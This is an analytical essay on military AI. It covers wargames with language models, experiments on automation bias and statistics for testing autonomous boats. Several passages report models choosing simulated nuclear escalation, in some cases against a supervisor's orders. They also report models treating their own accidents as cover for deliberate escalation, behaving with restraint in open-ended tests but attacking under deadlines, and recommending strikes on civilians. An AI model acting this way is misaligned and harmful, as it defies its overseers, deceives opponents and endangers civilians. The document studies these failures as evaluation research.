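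Kunertova concludes that how escalatory an attack is depends on the target, the physical damage and whether anyone dies, not on the use of AI by itself. The participants still saw nearby enemy troops as more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. She adds that the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI can raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. These conclusions are compatible, since Blue's cabinet might respond to a sunk ship in the same way whatever sank it, and still be more likely to lose a ship because two programs reacted to each other.

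The conclusion that AI itself doesn't matter is weaker than it looks, because it rests on what experts said in discussion and the scenario was not compared with one in which ordinary drones made the same attack. The experts were also mostly considering how NATO should respond, and a rival may set different thresholds. Kunertova herself notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly mentions drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use, which gives a Russian commander some reason to consider the type of weapon as well as the damage.

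A massed attack also does not test the hardest case in the strait, a single shot that may have been a malfunction. The participants did discuss this case, and pointed out that a dishonest attacker can exploit the uncertainty.

The ranking has another problem. Kunertova writes that jamming works only against autonomous drones that communicate with one another. If the swarm flies without links, defenders lose much of one of their two preferred responses. They may still deceive the drones' sensors, but otherwise they have to turn to missiles, guns or lasers sooner. Autonomy could therefore escalate a conflict by removing a mild option, even if nobody regards autonomy itself as a provocation.

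### The council that seemed unwilling to fight

In a game about Taiwan, a team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one led by people and one run by AI. The team backed down against the human council, but against the AI council it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast, in preparation for an invasion. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) suggests that signalling helped to cause the difference, because the human council seemed readier to act aggressively while the AI council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation. The AI also failed to answer some questions.

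The China team made only one final decision against each council, which is very little evidence. It may have learned something between the two decisions or changed its mind for other reasons, and the institute accepts that several factors may have contributed. The result is still a useful warning against judging an AI adviser only by its own choices. Researchers who did so might have called the AI council safe, even though its caution may have encouraged the other side to attack.

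### Experts and models in the same crisis

To find out whether language models choose as people do, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave both the same crisis in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). National security experts played a game about a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in 2026, and language models answered the same questions. In the game, a US carrier strike group meets a large number of small Chinese maritime militia vessels. The designers wanted to learn how AI-enabled weapons might affect escalation. The scenario is among the closest to the strait that researchers have given to models, because it involves many small boats whose intentions are unclear.

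Lamparth and colleagues turned each set of answers into 21 numbers. They then compared the human and model answers with random ones, using a statistical method that looks for the view of the data that best separates the groups. Even in that view, the human and model answers overlapped substantially, which is fairly good evidence that the models were producing broadly human answers rather than noise.

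Payne, however, summarises the same study as finding the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. Both findings can be true, because a model may agree with experts on most questions but differ on the few that involve opening fire, which determine whether a war starts. For a headquarters considering a model as an adviser, those differences matter much more than the average similarity.

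According to Payne, the models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The second weakness is serious for anyone rehearsing a crisis with software, because a planner needs to see how the crisis would differ if Red's commander were reckless rather than timid. If the software produces much the same Red every time, running it a thousand times adds very little.

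### Eight countries, one model and 27 choices

Much of the concern about language models in crises goes back to a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Rivera's team invented eight countries with their own histories and aims, and had a single model play all eight for 14 simulated days. Each day the model chose actions for each country from a menu of 27, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Another language model then wrote an account of the day's events, which became the starting point for the next day.

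"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. Each model played ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for 150 simulations in all. Every action had a score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Thirty offers of peace talks therefore offset one nuclear strike, so a few extreme choices can dominate a total.

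All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model that had not been further trained on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. Violent or nuclear choices were rare, but they occurred in most of the models and were hard to predict.

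Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, behaved similarly, and that better reasoning did not remove the behaviour. Some of the models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

Escalation varies a great deal from model to model. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that gave seven models 400 geopolitical scenarios, with 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. A small version of Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. A general finding that language models escalate is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which model was tested and which country it played.

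### Fifty words of instructions

Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could make a model escalate less. They repeated the neutral version of the earlier game with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose partly because it had little training against harmful answers. They changed its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, or added fewer than 50 words to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

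| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original instructions | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Model must first weigh its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model must first consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write a private note about de-escalation before acting reduced escalation much more than telling it what scholars know about escalation, which had very little effect. In the original version, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per simulation, or about six in total across all eight countries and ten runs. With the de-escalation note, there were none. Some escalation remained in every version, and escalation scores still rose over the 14 days.

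Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because simple measures can reduce escalation so much. They have a point about the earlier experiments, most of which made no attempt to restrain the models. But if 50 words can cut escalation by more than half, a different 50 words could presumably increase it, and a staff officer writing in a hurry may not know which effect his wording will have.

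The score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a country that gave way to every demand would score very well. All eight countries ran on the same model with the same added instructions, so they all became calmer together. In the strait, Blue can put cautious instructions in its own software but not in Red's. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of an agreement between rivals than of one side's restraint, and the Taiwan game suggests that one side's restraint may have quite different results.

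### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

Payne, of King's College London, had models play against one another in a longer and harsher game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without the numbers Payne used for scoring.

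Payne separates four levels: nuclear signalling (such as alerts and demonstrations), tactical nuclear use, threats of strategic nuclear strikes, and strategic nuclear war. Each model filled 14 seats, 12 in games against the other two models and two in a game against itself. His percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Model | Reached signalling | Reached tactical use | Reached strategic threat | Reached strategic war |
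|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of games. Payne also reports that 95% of games reached tactical nuclear use, but the share in which either side fired a nuclear weapon may be lower. His levels are points on a single scale, where tactical use starts at 450 and a strategic threat at 850, so a model that jumped straight to a strategic threat would count as having passed the point for tactical use. In one game, Claude's written reasoning favoured a strategic threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Each of the three models did choose a nuclear attack at least once.

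All-out strategic war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that Payne added to imitate accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The expanded campaign was already a nuclear attack, but in neither case had GPT-5.2 chosen to destroy the other country.

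Payne set the rate in the accident rule himself, so the game can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen. If a game includes 20 nuclear-level moves and each has a 10% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 88%. In Payne's tournament, 86% of games had at least one. The earlier example of the strait assumed one mistaken engagement in 10,000 encounters, and the game provides no evidence about which rate is more realistic.

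It does offer some evidence about what players may do after an accident. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so its opponent was in the same position as Red after one of Blue's boats fires. In their reasoning, models sometimes treated their own accidents as opportunities. Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one, and Gemini planned to exploit its new reputation for taking risks. If real governments also do this, Red has good reason to doubt Blue's apology even when the shot was an accident.

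### Why restraint lost

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it passed the tactical-use mark in one of six seats and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it passed the mark in all eight seats and won six games. Its median peak on Payne's scale rose from 175 to 900. Other models had come to predict restraint from it, and some kept doing so until the turn in which it attacked.

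Payne warns that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The shift is still large enough to matter for testing. A laboratory that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have seen it act with restraint, and might have approved it for a headquarters where every decision has a deadline.

The losses in the open-ended games look like the Taiwan result, in which an opponent saw a cautious AI and pressed harder. Payne takes them as support for the strategist Herman Kahn's argument that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage, but the rules of the game built in much of that advantage. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. A model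 that consistently held back was therefore bound to lose ground, whether or not restraint invites attack in real crises.

The same problem affects the game's most alarming result, that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened about 7% of the time. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. This may result from how companies train their models, or the models may have worked out from the course of play that holding back loses territory. Separating the two explanations would require running the game again with rules that sometimes reward compromise.

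Some of the differences between models are also uncertain because so few games were played. Claude never reached strategic war in 14 seats, which Payne describes as a firm ceiling. But a player that reaches strategic war in nearly one game in five would still have about a 5% chance of never reaching it in 14 games. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are enough to find broad patterns but not to establish every result, and he expected newer models to replace these soon. Dustin League and William Dawson ran their own game, with AI players as two nuclear-armed neighbours in a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they say that the cause of escalation by AI players is still unknown.

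### From the game to the boats

The games with language models can't be used to estimate the risk that one of Blue's boats will fire by mistake, because the boats don't run language models. Most autonomous weapons use software for recognising objects and navigating, and when it fails, it mistakes a fishing vessel for a patrol craft or loses its position. A language model in Payne's game fails by writing a coherent argument for a nuclear strike, and how often that happens is almost no evidence of how often recognition or navigation software fails.

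Some games with human players use machines closer to those that armed forces are buying. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop exercise, developed with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, about a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both it and China deploy large numbers of small uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. People steer some by remote control and AI runs others. In the scenario, a remote operator perceives very little of the situation even when the link works, a problem missing from the language-model games.

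In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare how remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles would perform at the level of a single company of troops. They had to change the game's engagement statistics, which determine who hits whom. Any game about the strait needs similar figures for a boat's sensor range, how often it picks the wrong target and how well it works under jamming. If the designers guess these figures, the players' decisions may still be interesting, but the number of accidents will mostly reflect the guesses.

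Language models matter more at headquarters. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US projects to use them for planning and advice. One, Thunderforge, is meant to draft plans and test courses of action, under human oversight, for the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Such a system might recommend sending Blue's boats across Red's line, or suggest what they should do once there, but it would not steer them.

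Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and recorded which targets they chose. All three models sometimes attacked civilian objects. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more expected harm to civilians as the conflicts went on. Drinkall doesn't claim that these figures predict how a military version would behave, since a contractor would adapt the model first. But the choice of supplier can change the number of civilian strikes recommended to a commander by a factor of almost four, at least before anyone adapts the model.

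When a language model only advises, people still decide whether to act on its advice. An officer might reject a reckless plan, or might approve it because the software is usually right and time is short. None of the games in which models control entire countries measures this, because no person can reject the models' decisions. Their results probably overstate the danger of a model that only advises, but by how much depends on how often officers would reject its reckless plans.

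### What people and models do differently

People in a wargame know that nobody will die, which is a familiar reason to distrust their choices, especially the bold ones. This objection has less force for language models. In a real headquarters, a model would also receive a text describing a crisis and reply with text, so its situation would differ less from the game than a person's would. Relief that an attack isn't real can't explain why a model recommends one in a game. However, real messages would be longer, messier and full of contradictions, and a model might respond differently to obvious fiction.

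Human and model games differ most clearly over nuclear weapons. The experts in Washington considered even a specialised nuclear weapon unacceptable over NATO territory. Kunertova also cites experimental wargames by Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum, in which players used low-yield nuclear weapons in place of larger ones, but having them did not seem to make players more likely to cross the nuclear threshold. Payne's models crossed it readily and treated the step from limited nuclear use to total war as the more important threshold.

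Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. That is plausible, but the experts and the models faced different scenarios. The experts discussed a single attack on an alliance with many options left, while the models played leaders who could lose everything by falling behind in a contest for territory. A human team under Payne's rules might also have used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave humans and models the same crisis and found a smaller difference, with broadly similar answers but more aggression from the models.

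Even the direction of the difference between models and people varies. The AI council in the Taiwan game seemed less willing to fight than the human one, and GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that two copies of it played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A game between two copies of Claude ended after seven turns, with nuclear weapons used on the fourth. A commander therefore can't assume that an AI adviser will be more or less aggressive than his staff. He would need to test the particular model with the instructions and deadlines it will have in use.

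The two kinds of game can't yet be compared on how players respond to the loss of uncrewed machines. Lin-Greenberg's result depends on how people value a crew, and the experiments with language models did not compare losing a drone with losing a pilot. If Blue's headquarters asked a model how to respond after an uncrewed boat was sunk, it would not know whether the model's advice would be as restrained as people's responses tend to be. Researchers could test this easily by giving a model two accounts of the same incident that differ only in whether anyone was aboard.

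The claim that fielding weapons before doctrine is ready creates danger has been tested even less. A proper test would give several groups of players the same machines but different guidance about who may release them and what to do when a link fails. Elbaum and Panter came closest by giving one model several sets of instructions, which made a large difference. But the model reread its instructions every turn, while Blue's officers would have to remember theirs when tired and with the radios jammed. A game that gave all the officers a new fleet of boats but trained only half of them in a procedure would bear directly on the claim.

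## Experiments on people supervising fast machines

A person in the loop can prevent a mistaken engagement only by noticing the software's error in time to act. People can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. An operator with this bias approves a shot at a fishing vessel that Blue's software has labeled a patrol craft. He can also miss a real threat because no alarm sounded.

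Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output when it is right, and it can be just as deadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

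### A second opinion on an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. After answering, most received advice and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice.

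After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. These figures are the evidence for the earlier point that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most likely to trust it too much.

Changing an answer was often sensible, though, because the advice was often right and people had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than a coin toss. The top of the scale also depends on few people, since only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. The results for people who had done badly during practice are better evidence that knowledge helps. When they followed the AI, those with little AI background were right about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot.

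If the curve is right, a short course on the new boats might make Blue's crews trust them more, and a longer course might then make the crews more careful. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone through training.

### Cadets, soldiers and a robot

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could confirm the answer from the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of these trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include the many trials in which the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for AI background, practice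 scores, age and sex.

Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that it does. The cadets were already better at the task in practice, with 77% correct compared with the civilians' 52%, and the academy had selected them. They also took the test three years after the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for only some of these differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates aversion to AI advice. Based on the number of trials, they appear to have counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

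The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But chance decided whether the advice was right, whatever the description, so the description gave the cadets no information about accuracy. This result matters more than the previous one for a navy that has just run a successful trial, because Blue's crews might respond to the publicity from their own trial in the same way.

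For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detailed information removed the gap, but making officers readier to approve strikes is an improvement only if the strikes are right. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study compares trust in two sources, so it doesn't establish how often people would catch a wrong target.

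A laboratory experiment found the opposite tendency, to defer too readily to a machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. A humanoid robot that had described itself as fallible then gave its opinion, which was random, although the participants did not know that. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%.

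Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task as a model of real targeting. The most likely reason their results differ from West Point's is that the cadets could check the AI's advice against a picture, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. They also never learned whether their earlier choices had been right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was useless. Blue's operator is more like the cadets when he has clear video and more like Holbrook's participants when he has only a blurred frame and a label.

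### What long use does to the supervisor

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. An operator who steers a boat has to keep that grasp up to date. An operator who only watches the boat steer itself may lose it, and when an alarm sounds after hours of quiet, may have to work out where every vessel is before judging the warning. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't measure this loss of awareness.

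People may supervise a machine less well when it is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. If Blue's boats were wrong once in 10,000 encounters, as in the earlier example, an operator might never see an error in training and would have little reason to expect one.

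Skills also decay when people stop using them, and working with a biased AI can make people's judgment worse. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images with help from a biased AI and then kept making its characteristic errors without it, apparently because they had learned its faulty rule. A navy that plans to fall back on human judgment when the software fails would therefore have to train its people without the software. The Australian Army Research Centre mentions the philosopher Shannon Vallor's related worry about "moral deskilling", in which soldiers lose practice at making hard ethical choices because a machine makes them instead.

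### Forty objects in two minutes

Even a perfectly alert operator can run out of time. In an illustrative attack, 40 unidentified objects fly towards Blue's base, and all of them will arrive within 120 seconds. If each needs 10 seconds of review, one operator can review only 12, leaving 28 unreviewed. Reviewing all 40 takes 400 seconds of work, so Blue needs four operators working at the same time.

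Ten seconds is a reasonable guess for a simple check. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan asked volunteers to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile by comparing each object's speed, altitude and other details with a decision tree. Each check took 9 to 15 seconds. At 15 seconds, one operator could review only eight of Blue's objects, and the base would need five operators. Trained crews might be faster, but the researchers excluded 10 of the 28 volunteers in their first experiment because they finished less than 55% of the work.

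The volunteers' error rates roughly fitted a simple model in which each person sorted ten objects properly in two minutes and the computer labelled the rest at random. In that model, most of the harm from overload comes from the objects nobody gets to. Blue therefore has to decide in advance what its guns do about the 28 objects its operator won't get to. The guns will hold fire on all 28 if every shot needs approval, but if the operator has only a veto, they will fire at whichever ones the software selects.

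Suppose 36 of the objects are attack drones and four are harmless, perhaps Green's reconnaissance drones. A person who follows the decision tree identifies 87% of hostile objects and mistakes 4.6% of harmless ones for hostile. The software in the experiment used a cruder tree, with rates of 81% and 18%. If every shot hits, these rates give the following averages.

| Arrangement | Attack drones that get through | Harmless objects hit |
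|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each shot | 27 | 0.06 |
| Four operators approve each shot | 5 | 0.2 |
| Software fires alone | 7 | 0.7 |
| Software fires, one operator can veto | 8 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the operator has time to check 12 of the software's proposed shots. He protects some harmless objects but wrongly spares a drone or two. The calculation assumes that his mistakes are independent of the software's. If he tends to agree with the software, as Holbrook's participants did with the robot, his veto helps less and the figure moves back towards 0.7. The results also depend on the software being weak. Kaza and colleagues deliberately made theirs less accurate than an unhurried person, and a better program could beat the four operators.

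### Approving a place and a time instead

Blue's commander could, for example, approve fire in advance on any small aircraft flying towards the base, within five kilometres, for the next 20 minutes. The 120-second limit then stops mattering because nobody reviews the objects one by one. But the commander has to predict what else might fly through the area before the permission expires, which is a different question from whether a particular object is a drone.

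In another illustrative calculation, one harmless aircraft enters the area each hour and the software mistakes 18% of them for attackers. If the commander permits it to engage for 20 minutes, it makes an average of 0.06 mistaken engagements. If the permission lasts a day, the average rises to 4.3. A larger area can also raise the average, as can a broad target class, since "small aircraft flying towards the base" may include a rescue helicopter. Limits on time, area and target class can be quite strict, but the commander has to exercise most of the judgment beforehand, when forecasting what the software will encounter.

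### What each form needs, and how jamming breaks it

| Form of control | Training | Interface | Communications | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each engagement | Recognising targets and rejecting bad advice | The evidence for each target, with the alternatives | A link until the moment of approval | No approval arrives, so real attackers may get through |
| Veto | Knowing the machine's habits and practising stopping it | Early warning of the next target and a quick way to stop | A fast link throughout the engagement | The weapon keeps firing unless its designers made it stop when the link fails |
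| Limits set in advance | Predicting who will enter the area and knowing where tests stopped | A map, a clock and a precise target class | None after launch, but reliable navigation | The weapon keeps to old limits, or attacks outside them if it mistakes its position |

An operator can judge only what the software shows him, even when his approval is required, which looks like the strictest form of supervision. War on the Rocks describes a failure in which the software filters out competing possibilities and presents a single best target. The officer may examine that target carefully and still miss the error because he never saw the better answer. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, by Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, argues that time pressure and opaque software can marginalise people who formally keep their authority. The Cove, an Australian Army discussion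 site, presents the case of a commander with ninety seconds to judge a recommendation from a partner's model that he neither built nor reviewed. Australia's March 2026 policy gives him principles but no operational standard.

A veto depends more on predictability. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* describes a missile-defence game in which people could override an automated aiming aid at any time. The researchers varied how reliable the aid was and whether its errors followed a pattern or were random. Predictable aids improved people's trust and performance. This makes sense because a person can learn to correct for an aid that always aims too far left, but not for one that errs at random.

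If designers let a weapon keep firing after the link fails, people can no longer veto its shots. They can only rely on limits set in advance, which may not have been planned carefully. Blue's and Green's crews need to know whether the weapon is designed to keep firing or hold fire when the link fails.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions that make autonomy necessary also make fragile software most dangerous, automation bias most intense and a human fail-safe unavailable. The concern about software is well founded, but once the communications link is lost, no operator is supervising the system. Automation bias is therefore harmful earlier, when an officer trusts the software enough to let it operate over a large area for a long time. The experiments on advice about single targets don't test that decision.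 Researchers could test it by asking officers to set limits for a jammed mission and then showing them what entered the area.

### Whether a human requirement costs lives

In the illustrative attack, 27 drones get through if one operator must approve every shot, and seven if the software fires alone. If people are sleeping at the base, some will die because of the approval requirement. The threat is plausible, since the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* predicts that networked swarms will be able to overwhelm even the best defences.

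Most of that disadvantage comes from having only one operator. With four operators, five drones get through, which is fewer than with the software alone. But drones are easier to add than trained people. Blue would need 34 operators to handle 400 objects in the same two minutes, and it can't put that many at every base.

A better reply is to give people the decisions where they help most. In simulations by Kaza and colleagues, software chose which objects to refer to a person, which made a combined measure of errors and workload at least 15% lower than referring objects at random. If Blue's software passed all four harmless objects to its operator, the average number of them hit would fall from 0.7 to about 0.2, and the guns would engage the obvious attackers at once. This works only if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, because the operator will never be asked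 about an object it misidentifies with high confidence. Hasty defensive fire can also kill people by mistake, as the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 showed.

Mass attack is therefore a good argument against requiring approval for every defensive shot, but not against advance limits or selective review. The argument also concerns close-range defence, where the operators may sit beside the guns with a wired connection that Red cannot jam, whereas for Blue's boats hunting targets in the strait, delay will often mean only a missed opportunity. Shereshevsky points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them. He contrasts a human process that finds a hundred targets in a year with software that produces fifty in a day. With that many targets, the time people need for review is one of the few remaining limits on how much a force destroys.

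## Tests and audits: what rapid validation proves

An officer who approves a shot, or sets limits for a boat that will be out of contact, relies on someone else's measurement of how often the software is wrong. That measurement comes from a series of tests, which armed forces in a hurry are now shortening. The tests should show that the weapon hits what its users aim at, which a force can show in a week, and that it seldom hits anything else, which may take years.

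### From simulation to combat

Simulation usually comes first because it is cheap and harms nobody. Blue's engineers can run their boats' software through a million simulated encounters, including some they could never stage, such as a crowded ferry crossing the line of fire. But the simulation contains only what the engineers thought to include. If they left out how heavy rain looks on radar, the million encounters provide no evidence of how the software performs in it.

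In a developmental test, engineers put the real boat in the water and compare its performance with its specification. They might check whether the radar finds a small vessel at five kilometres, changing one condition at a time to trace any fault. The test works only if somebody has written down what counts as a pass. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, found that Navy officials had defined no criteria for evaluating prototypes in a $4.3 billion programme to add 21 robotic vessels, according to Biometric Update's *GAO says US military playing too loose with AI development management*.

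In an operational test, ordinary sailors take over from the engineers, and a team playing Red tries to beat them. A boat that met every specification may turn out to have a warning light that tired people overlook. An exercise then adds other units and allies, and might be where Blue and Green first discover that they have no signal for a lost link. Exercises are mainly for training people, though, so when a boat breaks down, organisers have good reason to tow it away and carry on.

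In combat, unlike in tests, the enemy is really trying to win. Engineers should repeat earlier tests after any software change, mostly in simulation and partly at sea, because fixing one part of the software can cause an error in another.

Merging two of these steps sometimes makes sense. Sailors who join the developmental tests can find confusing controls while they are still easy to change, and a single day at sea provides data for both steps. But if the engineers stay aboard to restart a frozen computer, nobody learns what the crew can do alone. A force that goes straight from developmental tests to combat gets its first evidence of how crews perform from its own losses. The retest is probably the easiest step to skip, because a boat with new software looks the same as the boat that passed.

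### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose Blue's boats meet a harmless vessel in each of n trials and never fire on one. If the true rate of mistaken engagements is p per encounter and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually exclude any rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate they can't exclude, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

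| Clean trials, no failures | Highest failure rate not excluded | Time needed at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Half a day |
| 30 | 9.5% | A day and a half |
| 300 | 1% | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 4 years |

One failure along the way raises the number of trials in the last row to about 47,000.

The 1% bound is an upper limit, so boats with 300 clean trials may have a far lower error rate. But 300 trials hardly distinguish good boats from bad ones. In the earlier model of encounters in the strait, one mistake in 10,000 encounters left Blue safer overall, while one in 1,000 could leave it much less safe. Boats with the worse rate would still get through 300 trials without a mistake 74% of the time, compared with 97% for boats with the better rate.

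Effectiveness is much quicker to show. If a boat hits nine targets in ten shots, the same 95% standard excludes a true hit rate below about 61%, which may be enough to make Red hesitate. Ten encounters with fishing vessels without a mistake exclude only mistake rates above 26%. A navy can therefore have its evidence for deterrence by the end of the first week but still be gathering evidence about the risk of accidental war years later.

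Waiting also carries risk. In the earlier example, an undeterred Red attacked about once in fifty years, so spending four years on tests would carry roughly an 8% risk of an attack that the boats might have prevented. One way for Blue to shorten the wait is to concentrate its tests on hard cases. If the software made mistakes only with vessels shaped like patrol craft, and those were one in a hundred of the vessels it met, 300 clean trials against them would exclude an overall error rate above 1 in 10,000. But this requires knowing where the software fails, and nobody would have thought to test for the glint of sunlight that it mistakes for a rocket.

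Blue can also send the boats to sea with their weapons locked and record what they would have fired at. In a strait where they see 100 vessels a day, they would record 30,000 encounters in 300 days, in real traffic and weather. Many of those would be with the same ferries on the same routes, so the record would be weaker evidence than 30,000 independent trials, but still much stronger than a fortnight on a range.

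### When the record stops applying

The formula assumes that trials are independent and that they resemble the conditions of use. If Blue runs 30 trials a day for ten days, and the software's errors depend mainly on the light and the sea that day, the effective number of independent trials is closer to ten than 300. The bound then rises from 1% towards 26%.

Jamming breaks the second assumption because it changes which parts of the system are working. A boat that has lost satellite navigation and its radio link relies on different sensors and software, so trials without jamming provide little evidence of how it will perform under jamming. New terrain has a similar effect. Software that never confused a trawler with a patrol craft in one sea may confuse them in another where trawlers are shaped differently.

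A system has no fixed failure rate when Red uses decoys against it. A test samples encounters more or less at random, but Red looks for an arrangement of metal and radio signals that fools the software and then repeats it. An error that would turn up once in a million ordinary encounters could happen every day if Red found it useful. Testers can hire a skilled team to attack the system, which finds faults quickly but does not measure how common they are.

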